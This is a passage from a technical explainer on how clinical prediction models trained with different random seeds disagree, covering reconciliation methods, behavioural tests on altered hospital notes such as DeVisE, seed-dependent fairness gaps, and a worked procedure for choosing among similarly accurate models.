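With *k* = 30 and ε = 0.3, this is 8%. Reaching 95% would take 1,066 nearby points per patient. The formula also applies only when ε exceeds a quantity that depends on the whole family of models, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity cannot be computed directly. The guarantee covers the average of the models, but a hospital that retrains gets one new model. The case for the method therefore depends on the measured correlations.

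They also applied the stability measure, S, to about 100,000 hospital readmission records, where training 40 models would have taken more than five days. Stability averaged 0.87 for correct predictions and 0.57 for incorrect ones, a wider gap than for confidence, which averaged 0.90 and 0.80. They report that 20% of predictions were confident but unstable, using a cut-off of 0.75 for both measures. But they also report that 22% had low confidence and high stability, which is impossible under their formula. A nearby point with a higher probability than the patient's contributes *f*(x), the model's confidence, to S, and one with a lower probability contributes less, so S can never exceed *f*(x). Either they calculated stability differently from the published definition or the breakdown is wrong, so the 20% figure is also doubtful. They did not check the readmission stability scores against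 retrained models.

The method needs access to embeddings, which companies that sell models online often do not provide. It is also untested on long admission notes. These can have hundreds of tokens, compared with a few dozen values in a table row, so they may need a different amount of noise.

### Reconciling models that disagree

Disagreement can also be used to correct models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published a procedure for this in 2023, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to implement it. Because nobody can observe one patient's true risk, the procedure compares the models' predictions for groups of patients, where deaths can be counted. If two models predict clearly different average risks for the same group, at least one must be wrong about that group.

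1. Find the patients for whom the two predicted risks differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.1.
2. Separate those to whom the first model assigns the higher risk from those to whom the second does.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the observed death rate, and find the largest error.
4. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the size of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the chosen amount for only a small share of patients.

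Suppose model A predicts an average risk of 0.40 for a group of 200 patients, model B predicts 0.20, and 44 of the patients died, a rate of 0.22. Model A's predictions are 0.18 too high on average, so the procedure lowers each of them by 0.18. This reduces the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, by 0.18², or 0.032, within the group. Every correction lowers a Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Behzad and colleagues tested the procedure on five datasets about crime, income, credit and census records, and the models quickly became almost identical.

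The proof assumes that the group is large enough to give a reliable death rate. In a group of 50 patients with a true rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a correction could easily add noise. Testing the corrected models on patients not used to make the corrections would show whether it had.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) extended the idea to 25 models at a time. A Rashomon set is a set of models that are about equally accurate. This version shifts the worse model partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models. On four datasets, it made predictions that differed by more than 0.05 between 91 and 99.8% less common. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than when the original models were averaged. None of the datasets was clinical,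 and the models were standard ones such as decision forests and small neural networks.

Reconciliation barely corrected errors that the models shared, reducing the average gap between a prediction and the outcomes of similar cases by only 1 to 5%. Haghighat and colleagues therefore added local patching, which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of a test case's nearest neighbours in the validation set and shifts predictions that are consistently too high or too low. This reduced the gap by 6 to 14%, but in all four datasets accuracy was 0.1 to 2.3% lower than with plain averaging.

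Another of their techniques, outlier correction, would be risky in a hospital. It finds cases where the outcome is the opposite of what the models confidently predict on average, and reverses the label before retraining. That makes sense if the label is a clerical error. But when a patient with a low predicted risk dies, the record is usually right, and reversing the label would train the model to ignore unexpected deaths.

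### Cost and unanimous errors

An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation as a single model, both to train and to run on each note. A team that has already trained several models to estimate the spread between runs can reuse them, which avoids the extra training. With LoRA, the models can also share one copy of the pre-trained weights and add a small adapter each, which saves memory but not running time. Lockfisch and colleagues found that five models were enough for a substantial improvement, but they also cite advice from Riley and Collins to train at least 200 models, each on a different resample of the patients. Training that many is rarely feasible for large networks, but it measures how much a prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the training data, which changing the seed does not.

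Reviewing deferred patients also takes up doctors' time. If a ward has no capacity for extra reviews, it can instead average the models' predicted risks, which gives a prediction for every patient. Averaging makes predictions less dependent on the random seed but does not show doctors which ones are uncertain.

Unanimous errors are a more serious problem because an ensemble would return them without a warning. On chest X-rays, the models were wrong about 17% of the time and disagreed at most 4% of the time, so any two of them must have both been wrong on at least 13% of cases. McCoy and colleagues' models averaged 1% accuracy on misleading sentences with passive verbs. A ten-model ensemble would defer at most about a tenth of those sentences and get nearly all the rest wrong.

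Fine-tuning the same checkpoint with more seeds will not reveal an error that every run inherits from it. Results from the MultiBERTs suggest that models from different checkpoints share fewer errors in some tasks, but these models may still have learned the same mistake from the same patient records. Hospitals that act automatically on unanimous predictions therefore need to check a random sample of them against what happened to the patients, as well as review the cases on which the models disagree.

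## Testing behaviour that accuracy does not show

A behavioural test changes one thing in the input and records how the prediction changes. It can reveal what in the notes the models respond to and expose errors that all the models make, which counting disagreements between models cannot do. Van Aken and colleagues used this method to test how models respond to a patient's age, gender and ethnicity.

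D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation and describe two other kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation compares a model's accuracy across groups of real patients. A shifted evaluation measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. Unlike these two, a contrastive evaluation does not need recorded outcomes, so a hospital can run one on any set of notes.

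### How to run a behavioural test

1. Choose one clinical variable, such as the respiratory rate.
2. Decide in advance which way the prediction should move. Raising the rate from 16 to 28 breaths a minute, for example, should raise the risk of death.
3. Change that variable wherever the note mentions it, and leave everything else alone.
4. Check the altered notes.
5. As a control, make a harmless edit of about the same length to each original note.
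6. Run the model on every version. Record the size and direction of each change, and whether the prediction crosses the decision threshold.
7. Repeat the test on several models fine-tuned from each checkpoint with different seeds.

The second step matters because people can find a medical reason for almost any result once they have seen it. The third step can follow the simple design in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which adds a single phrase to a patient's description, such as a statement that the patient is uninsured, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged.

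Automatic edits can go wrong. In *DeVisE*, Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find the vital signs in hospital notes, and a manual review found errors in 5% of them. They then compared each altered note with its original using a program that lists every difference, and corrected unexpected changes by hand.

The invented example below shows what to record. A program raises the respiratory rate in four notes, and the ward reviews patients whose predicted risk is above 0.30.

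| Note | Original risk | Altered risk | Change | Crosses 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 | No |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.33 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 | No |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | +0.03 | No |

The average change is +0.02, but the average absolute change is 0.04. Three of the four predictions move in the expected direction, and one in four flips. A team needs all of these numbers because the average alone would hide the fall in note 3, and the flip rate depends on how many patients are near the threshold.

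### Why the test needs a control edit

Almost any edit to the input can change a model's prediction. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the rewording test, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

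The control has to reword about as much text as the edit being tested changes. On one triage question, a Llama model's flip rate (how often its answer changed) rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues used matched controls to repeat an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect triage decisions. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, and none involved gender. However, the study had only 100 patient descriptions, and rewording can alter a sentence's medical meaning, which makes the control too strict.

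Similar flip rates also don't rule out a bias, because random flips go both ways while a bias pushes predictions in one direction. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman produced a flip rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than the control edit did, but it clearly lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5 on average.

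### Comparing checkpoints with several seeds

For one fine-tuned model, the average response to an edit is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(xᵢ′) − *f*(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is an original note, xᵢ′ its altered version and *n* the number of notes. Each seed gives its own value of *d*. To compare two checkpoints with *m* runs each, a team divides the difference between their average values by its standard error, √(2*s*²/*m*), where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* between runs of the same checkpoint.

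In the earlier invented example, changing women to men raised the predicted risk by an average of 1.1 percentage points for checkpoint A and 1.9 for checkpoint B, a difference of 0.8. With four fine-tuning runs per checkpoint and a variance of 0.053 between runs, the standard error of that difference is 0.16. The difference is about five times its standard error, so random variation between fine-tuning runs is unlikely to explain it.

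### Vital signs in DeVisE

DeVisE is a behavioural test for language models that read hospital notes. The published 2026 version uses 1,001 notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and 166,731 altered versions of them. It tests eight language models without fine-tuning them. Each model receives a note and an instruction to predict either whether the patient will die or which of four ranges the length of the intensive-care stay will fall in. The 2025 version tested five models, and also fine-tuned models to predict the length of the whole hospital stay.

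The edits change age, gender, ethnicity or one of five vital signs. Every patient has a raw note, which keeps the original text available on admission, and a template note, which lists only these eight values. Tagliabue and colleagues used clinical guidelines to divide each vital sign into ranges and gave each range a severity score. A heart rate of 51 to 90 scores 0, 91 to 110 scores 1 and 111 to 130 scores 2. Changing a heart rate from 94 to 120 raises the severity score by 1, so the predicted stay should get longer.

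| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Expected change in stay | Change in the average predicted stay, weighted by the probability of each range |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the whole set of probabilities moves, from 0 to 1 |
| Flip rate | Share of edits that change the most probable range |
| Correct direction | Share of edits for which the predicted stay moves the same way as severity |
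| Monotonicity | Share of steps along the severity scale where the average change follows the expected order |
| Change in perplexity | How much less probable the altered text is under the model |

If an edit moves 10% of the probability from a range with an average stay of 3 days to one with 14, the expected stay rises by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 days. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q, with their average, M:

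JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

If the predicted probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question moves from 95% to 85%, the divergence is about 0.02. The flip rate does not include this change, because the answer is still yes.

Phi4 and Meditron3-Phi4 are useful to compare because Meditron3-Phi4 is Phi4 with further training on medical text. In the 2026 results, they had almost the same scores for predicting length of stay. On template notes, precision (the share of predictions for each length-of-stay range that are correct, averaged over the ranges) was 0.18 for Phi4 and 0.17 for Meditron3-Phi4. The 2025 version details how they behaved on template notes, again without fine-tuning.

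| Result on template notes | Phi4 | Meditron3-Phi4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.187 | 0.327 |
| Vital-sign edits that flipped the prediction | 41% | 73% |
| Vital-sign edits that lengthened the predicted stay | 76% | 96% |
| Average increase when the stay lengthened (days) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Average divergence | 0.158 | 0.029 |
| Change when the patient became 76 to 100 years old (days) | +3.4 | +0.9 |
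| Change when the patient became 18 to 35 years old (days) | −4.3 | −2.6 |

Meditron3-Phi4's probabilities moved much less than Phi4's, but its predictions flipped more often. This is probably because its top two ranges were often nearly tied, so a small change could reverse their order. Which model appears more sensitive therefore depends on whether a team measures flips or divergence. On raw notes, which contain much more information, edits to vital signs flipped only 2% of Phi4's predictions and 4% of Meditron3-Phi4's.

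Meditron3-Phi4 is the result of one training run, so these differences may not all come from the medical text.

The direction scores in the 2025 version are doubtful. Most patients had values in or near the normal range, so most edits should have made them sicker. Meditron3-Phi4 predicted a longer stay after 96% of edits, but scored only 35% for correct direction. The calculation may have mishandled minus signs. The published scale gives dangerously low values a negative score, such as −3 for very low oxygen. Tagliabue and colleagues' worked example correctly ignores the minus sign, but if the calculation kept it, a fall from normal to life-threatening oxygen levels would count as an improvement.

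The models also had little skill at predicting length of stay. In the 2026 version, their average recall (the share of patients in each length-of-stay range that a model identifies, averaged over the four ranges) was 0.25 on template notes and 0.29 on raw notes, while guessing gives 0.25. A plausible response to a vital sign therefore does not show that a model predicts well.

### A model that predicts no deaths

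On template notes, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy for predicting death, 0.93. Its F1 was only 0.48. About 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. The other scores of such a model follow from simple arithmetic:

| Score | Survivors | Deaths | Average | Published for GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.93 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
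| Recall | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

All the published scores match, so GPT-OSS-120B must have predicted survival for every patient or nearly every patient. Changing a vital sign can therefore hardly affect its predictions. A hospital would choose this model if it looked only at accuracy, and might call it robust if it looked only at how often predictions flipped.

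The model was more responsive to raw notes. Its precision on them was 0.61 and its recall 0.67, so it identified some of the deaths. When a program altered the vital signs in raw notes, the model's perplexity rose far more than that of the other models. It evidently processed the changed numbers, even though its predictions from the template notes did not use them.

Standard statistical models show the same problem. A random forest trained on the template values also had an accuracy of 0.93, but its F1 was 0.00 when calculated for deaths alone rather than averaged over deaths and survivors. A logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.65 and found 66% of the deaths. It was the least accurate of these models but the most useful for finding patients at risk, although about seven in eight of its warnings were false.

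In the 2025 version, Tagliabue and colleagues got a similar result after fine-tuning Phi4, Llama 3, OpenBioLLM and DeepSeek R1 Distill on the same MIMIC-IV notes to predict length of stay. On template notes, each model had an accuracy of 0.722 and an F1 of 0.210. A model that always predicts the most common range, three days or less, would get exactly these scores. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.722/1.722 = 0.839 for that range and zero for the other three, which averages to 0.210. Always predicting that range also explains why none of the four models' predictions flipped.

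Four models fine-tuned on the same records had identical accuracy and flip rates, and only the size of the change in their probabilities after an edit distinguished them. Edits that lengthened the predicted stay added an average of 0.14 days for Phi4 and 0.46 days for Llama 3.

### Retinal scans from an unseen camera

D'Amour and colleagues tested medical models that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, ten networks detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. All ten started from the same weights, pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and differed only in the random values at the start of fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used images from a fifth.

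The networks' AUROCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the researchers found a significant difference between the two standard deviations (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). This result does not fully rule out an effect of sample size, because even if all the networks were equally good, chance would spread their scores about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times more widely on the smaller set. The significance test allows for uncertainty in each standard deviation but not for this expected difference between them.

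Calibration gives stronger evidence. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get well-calibrated risk estimates from one network and misleading ones from the other, and tests on the old cameras would not have shown which network would do which.

### Permutation tests and skin types

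A permutation test deals with sample size more directly. D'Amour and colleagues used one on ten networks that classify skin conditions, again with different random values at the start of fine-tuning. Accuracy varied more between the networks within some skin types than over the whole test set. To find out whether small groups explained this, the researchers took these steps:

1. Calculate each network's accuracy on one skin type, and the variance of these ten accuracies.
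2. Shuffle the skin-type labels among all the test images, which creates random groups of the same sizes.
3. Calculate the variance again for the random group.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of random groups with a variance at least as large as the real one.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

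Only type IV, moderately brown skin, varied more than a random group of the same size usually would. This is weak evidence, because four independent tests would by chance produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The researchers call the result exploratory. For type V, 109 images are too few to show much either way.

Another permutation test checks whether the models differ in quality. It shuffles errors between models instead of labels between images. For each image, the analyst keeps the number of models that were wrong but randomly chooses which ones. If the real accuracies vary more than the accuracies after shuffling, some models are consistently better than others.

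D'Amour and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied among 50 ordinary image networks and among 30 larger ones. On standard photographs, it varied about as much as random errors would produce (p = 0.20 and 0.47). On photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, it varied more than that (p = 0.002 and below 0.001). This agrees with Jordan's finding that differences between runs are mostly chance on familiar data and more often real on unfamiliar data.

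### Kidney injury and the time of a blood test

The third medical experiment used structured health records instead of images or text. In 2019, Tomašev and colleagues built a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues retrained it on the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three types of recurrent network, which process a record step by step, and five random seeds for each type. The 15 models scored similarly on ordinary test data, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure of how well a model finds true cases without false alarms.

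Doctors diagnose kidney injury by measuring creatinine in the blood. Most hospital patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel, while patients who need closer monitoring also have it at other times, often with fewer other tests alongside it. A model can therefore predict kidney injury partly from the time of the test and the number of tests ordered with it. Such a model may work well at one hospital and fail at another with a different routine.

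To measure how much the models relied on these habits, the researchers moved every patient's record to a different time of day. They then repeated the evaluation with all blood tests removed except a basic panel of seven. The models' scores fell and spread further apart, especially when the researchers made both changes.

Part of the spread among the 15 models comes from their different network types, so the researchers also compared two models of one type that differed only in their seed. One was far more sensitive to the altered times and tests than the other. The alterations flipped some of each model's decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital that changed its blood-test schedule would therefore get new false alarms and missed cases, and which ones it got would depend on the seed.

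Some fall in accuracy is reasonable after either change, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests contain medical information. But that cannot explain why two models with the same design and data reacted so differently. The researchers also trained a model without the time of day, and it scored just as well on ordinary test data, so developers could remove the time before training.

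### Differences between groups that change with the seed

A model's accuracy can also differ between groups of patients, and this gap varies with the seed. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained ClinicalBERT classifiers on MIMIC-III notes to predict death in hospital or one of 25 conditions. They used 1,000 pairs of seeds, with one seed in each pair for the starting values and the other for the order of the examples. Even among seeds whose validation AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, the gaps between ethnic groups on the test data varied widely.

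Scores vary more for minority groups largely because those groups are small. The mortality test set had 1,860 White patients but only 49 Asian patients. For an AUROC of 0.80 and a death rate of 10%, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.02 for the White patients and 0.12 for the Asian patients. When Amir and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, the scores varied about as much for the majority as for the minorities.

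They also tried to select seeds that were both accurate and fair. This failed because, in most tasks, the fairness gaps on validation data had little or no correlation with those on test data. A developer who picks the seed with the smallest validation gap is therefore probably picking one whose gap is small by chance.

Other studies also found that gaps between groups can vary while accuracy stays stable. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned language models to detect toxic comments. For one model, DeBERTa-L, accuracy averaged over the two classes varied only from 0.79 to 0.80 between seeds, while a measure of the gap between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

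Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause. They trained small networks on census data and photographs of faces and compared results for women and men with a measure called average odds:

½ (|TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |FPR₁ − FPR₂|).

Within each group, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the condition whom the model detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without it whom the model wrongly flags. The gap is the average of the differences in TPR and FPR between the two groups. If the TPRs are 70% and 60%, and the FPRs are 10% and 8%, respectively, the gap is ½(0.10 + 0.02) = 0.06.

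In one experiment, 50 networks had different starting weights but the same data order, and another 50 had the same starting weights but different data orders. During training, the gap rose and fell together across runs in the first set, with an average correlation of 0.94, but not in the second, where the correlation was 0.04. The order of the examples therefore determined nearly all the variation, and the most recent updates had the strongest influence. Predictions changed most often for women with high incomes, the least represented group.

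Someone could exploit this influence by choosing the order of the training data. Ganesh and colleagues gave trained networks one more pass through the same data, placing a balanced mix of high- and low-income women at the end. This reduced the gap about as much as established bias-reduction methods do. A different order widened the gap, with little effect on overall accuracy. An auditor who sees only the data and the accuracy would not notice either change.

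They also suggest a substitute for repeated training that takes less computation. The distribution of gaps over 200 late passes of one run closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs, so a developer could measure the gap in the model saved after each of these passes. But their networks trained for 300 passes and had stopped improving before the 100th. Clinical language models often train for only a few passes with a learning rate that falls to zero, which leaves few comparable versions to measure. Dodge and colleagues found that starting values mattered as much as data order in fine-tuning BERT, so a single run, which has only one set of starting values, could miss a large part of the variation.

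Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy found the same instability in a current speech-recognition model (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026). They fine-tuned it with six seeds on 460 hours of recorded books. The share of words it got wrong differed between seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on similar recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. In a separate test, it differed by 4.68 points for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, while the usual confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

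When Ginjala and colleagues increased their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed. The differences between these models were therefore real, unlike much of the variation in the MIMIC-III study. However, most of the variation in the accent gap arose because some runs were worse on all accents. The gap between ethnic groups depended much less on overall accuracy.

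They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%. Compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in both the gap between women and men and the gap between age groups. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect, but making three passes through the original data instead of one increased it.

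A difference between two single runs is larger than the usual variation between seeds only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations. In the speech study, this threshold was 0.30 for the ethnicity gap, which is the range of group error rates divided by the overall error rate. The same rule applies to a clinical model's response to an altered note, using the standard deviation measured for that response.

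### What altered patients cannot show

Altered patient records have no real outcomes, so a behavioural test can measure how much a prediction changes but not how much it should change. A team can partly check this by comparing predicted and observed death rates among real patients who breathed fast, but those patients also differ from other patients in many ways.

Some of the altered notes describe patients who could not exist. DeVisE draws values at random from each severity range, and its range for life-threateningly low oxygen saturation runs from 1% to 91%. About two thirds of the whole numbers in that range are 60 or lower, and a saturation that low would be extraordinary in a patient whose note otherwise describes a calm conversation. The lowest range for heart rate starts at one beat a minute. A model's response to such notes is weak evidence of how it would respond to real emergencies,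 in which several vital signs usually change together.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has a language model propose the smallest realistic change that would alter the answer to a medical question, and an automated judge rates how plausible the change is. For example, changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg in a question about a heparin dose scored four out of five. The study rejects proposals that change several details at once. It also counts a proposal as invalid if the answer stays the same, which suits its purpose but would bias a test of sensitivity, because an unchanged answer is a valid result in such a test.

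Researchers disagree about whether a model is at fault when its response changes after a demographic edit. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) treats any change in response as a fault. It altered gender, urban or rural residence, and age within the same risk band in 40 cases where these details should not matter. Yang and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes be right to rely on demographic details, and claim only to measure whether it relies on them. They still hold that a patient's race should not affect a prescription for pain medication if everything else is equal.

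A risk model may need to respond to ethnicity because death rates can differ between groups for reasons the note leaves out, such as how late patients reach hospital. A model that ignored the difference would then underestimate the risk for one group. However, van Aken and colleagues point out that the records may carry the biases of past care, which is a reason not to let the model respond to ethnicity. Fairness measures differ on how far predictions may vary between groups. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group, whereas average odds allows different shares if the outcomes differ.

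Length of stay is especially hard to interpret. In the published figures of the 2025 version of DeVisE, changing a patient's ethnicity to Black lengthened the predicted stay in all five models, by 0.08 to 0.53 days. Tagliabue and colleagues nevertheless write that all five predicted shorter stays for Black patients, and they interpret this as a sign of social bias. Either result could look like bias, since a shorter stay can mean a milder illness or an early discharge, and a longer one can mean a more serious illness or more thorough care.

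## Choosing and documenting a model when accuracy scores are close

A hospital that has trained several candidate models has to choose one, even if the differences between their AUROCs could be due to chance. The procedure below first rules out candidates based on accuracy, then chooses among the rest based on behaviour. It requires several fine-tuning runs from each checkpoint and four separate groups of patients, for training, validation, selection and a final test.

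### A selection procedure

1. Before training, set a minimum AUROC, a decision threshold and the largest acceptable loss of AUROC. The minimum could be the score of the warning system the ward already uses.
2. Compare each checkpoint's average AUROC with the leader's. Drop a checkpoint if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, or if the interval extends beyond the largest acceptable loss.
3. Recalibrate every run on the validation patients.
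4. On the selection patients, run the behavioural tests on every run and measure how often runs of the same checkpoint disagree.
5. Ask doctors whether the models' responses are plausible, without telling them which model produced which response.
6. Choose a checkpoint, and decide whether to deploy one run or an ensemble.
7. Test exactly that model once, on the patients reserved for the final test.

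The second step requires both conditions because, with few test patients, poor models would meet the first one. If no other model meets both, the leading model is selected.

The decision about an ensemble comes before the final test because an ensemble is a different model from any of its members.

### A worked example with fifteen runs

Every number in this example is invented. A hospital fine-tunes checkpoints A, B and C five times each to predict death in hospital. Among the selection patients, 10.5% died. The ward reviews everyone with a predicted risk above 0.30. The minimum AUROC is 0.82, and the largest acceptable loss is 0.015.

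The last two columns show how the average recalibrated risk changes, in percentage points, when a program raises the respiratory rate from 16 to 28 or changes the patient's sex from female to male. The hospital subtracted the effect of a harmless control edit from both columns.

| Run | AUROC | Average risk before recalibration | Faster breathing | Woman to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.846 | 0.21 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
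| A2 | 0.851 | 0.26 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| A3 | 0.843 | 0.18 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| A4 | 0.849 | 0.24 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| A5 | 0.846 | 0.21 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| B1 | 0.843 | 0.14 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| B2 | 0.841 | 0.16 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| B3 | 0.846 | 0.13 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| B4 | 0.842 | 0.15 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| B5 | 0.843 | 0.17 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| C1 | 0.826 | 0.12 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| C2 | 0.829 | 0.11 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| C3 | 0.823 | 0.13 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
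| C4 | 0.828 | 0.12 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| C5 | 0.824 | 0.12 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

The next table gives the averages for each checkpoint. The intervals combine the spread between runs with a standard error of 0.003 from the choice of test patients.

| Checkpoint | AUROC | Shortfall from A (95% interval) | Faster breathing | Woman to man | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.847 | – | +0.2 | +1.3 | 4.0% |
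| B | 0.843 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) | +2.8 | +0.4 | 2.4% |
| C | 0.826 | 0.021 (0.014 to 0.028) | +2.4 | +0.5 | 2.6% |

All three checkpoints reach the minimum AUROC. C is ruled out because its interval excludes zero, although it behaves nearly as well as B. B remains a candidate because its interval includes zero and has an upper limit below 0.015.

B responds to faster breathing much more strongly than A. The difference is 2.6 points, about eight times its standard error. Two of A's runs predict a lower risk when the patient breathes faster. One of them is A2, which has the highest AUROC of all fifteen runs, so a team that looked only at accuracy would deploy it.

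B's runs also agree with each other more often than A's do. Each run flags about 8% of patients. For every 100 patients that one run of A flags, a second run of A leaves about 25 unflagged, compared with about 15 for B.

Three doctors then compare 60 original notes with their altered versions. They find B's response plausible in 49 cases and A's in 31. They also notice that neither model's prediction changes much when oxygen saturation falls, which the hospital records as a known weakness. Doctors' judgement also has limits, because a response that looks wrong to them can match the records. For example, patients who receive intensive treatment may die less often because of it. A model that has learned this pattern may predict deaths well but be dangerous to use for deciding who needs treatment.

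The hospital chooses B. It has spare computing power, so it averages the predicted risks from all five runs. It then recalibrates the average, because averaging tends to pull high and low risks towards the middle. If it wanted a single run, it could take the one with the median AUROC rather than B3, whose small lead may be luck.

The final test uses 6,000 notes from later admissions, including 630 deaths. The ensemble's AUROC is 0.845 (95% interval 0.826 to 0.864), which is above the minimum. If the ensemble had failed, the hospital would have needed notes from new patients to test another candidate, because testing successive models on the same notes would make the final test a second round of selection. McKinney and colleagues describe a further level of evidence, silent deployment, in which the model makes predictions for current patients without affecting their care.

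### The case for accuracy

AUROC compares predictions with what happened to real patients, which a test on altered notes cannot do. Choosing B over A may therefore cost something, and the hospital should estimate how much. McKinney and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis for models whose output leads directly to a clinical action. It calculates a net benefit at a threshold *t*,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

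where TP is the number of flagged patients who died, FP the number of flagged patients who survived, and *n* the number of all patients. At a threshold of 0.30, finding one patient who would die is worth 2.3 false alarms.

Suppose A and B each flag 80 of 1,000 patients, and 41 of the patients flagged by A and 40 of those flagged by B died. The net benefit is 0.0243 for A and 0.0229 for B. The difference is equivalent to correctly flagging 1.4 more patients who die per 1,000 without extra false alarms, or about 29 a year in a hospital with 20,000 admissions. The true difference might be zero or favour B, as the interval for the AUROC gap shows. But a hospital that chooses B should publish this estimate with its reasons.

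Higher accuracy can also reduce conflicting predictions, because whenever two models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong. However, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developing more accurate models can increase disagreement. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which depend more on random choices in training.

In an example from Black and colleagues, a simple type of model is about 75% accurate and a complex type reaches 92%. Two simple models could disagree on up to 50% of cases, and two complex ones on up to 16%. But the simple models might actually disagree on only 1% of cases and the complex ones on 10%. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement, but greater flexibility can bring actual disagreement closer to that maximum. Black and colleagues also prove that models must become alike as they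 approach the best possible predictor, but they think current models are too far from it for this to help. A hospital therefore cannot infer disagreement from accuracy and has to measure it.

Developers can also overfit behavioural tests. If they add training notes with altered respiratory rates, the model may pass the respiratory rate test and still respond badly to other signs of breathing trouble. One safeguard is to keep some tests hidden until the final stage. For instance, the hospital could choose the model using tests of respiratory rate and temperature, then check the choice with a blood pressure test.

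The criteria are also open to dispute. Most doctors would expect faster breathing to raise the risk of death, but they may disagree about how much a patient's gender should matter. The hospital should therefore record the criteria, and who set them, in advance.

### Choosing a fairer model at no cost in accuracy

Black and colleagues argue that when many models are equally accurate, developers can choose the fairest or most interpretable one without giving up accuracy. They cite research by Rodolfa and colleagues, who reduced differences between groups this way in criminal justice, housing and education.

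Under US law, a lender may be liable for a practice that harms a protected group if another practice would meet the same business need with less harm. An equally accurate model with smaller differences between groups could be such an alternative. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that companies should have a duty to search for such models in housing, employment and credit. The proposal does not cover health care, but a hospital can apply the same reasoning.

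Whether the hospital can choose between models without losing accuracy depends on how close two scores must be to count as equal. Black and colleagues give the example of two models with accuracies of 97.8989% and 97.8990%. The accuracies of checkpoints A and B differ by more than that, and the hospital knows only that B has not been shown to be worse. Its choice limits the likely loss of accuracy but does not rule one out.

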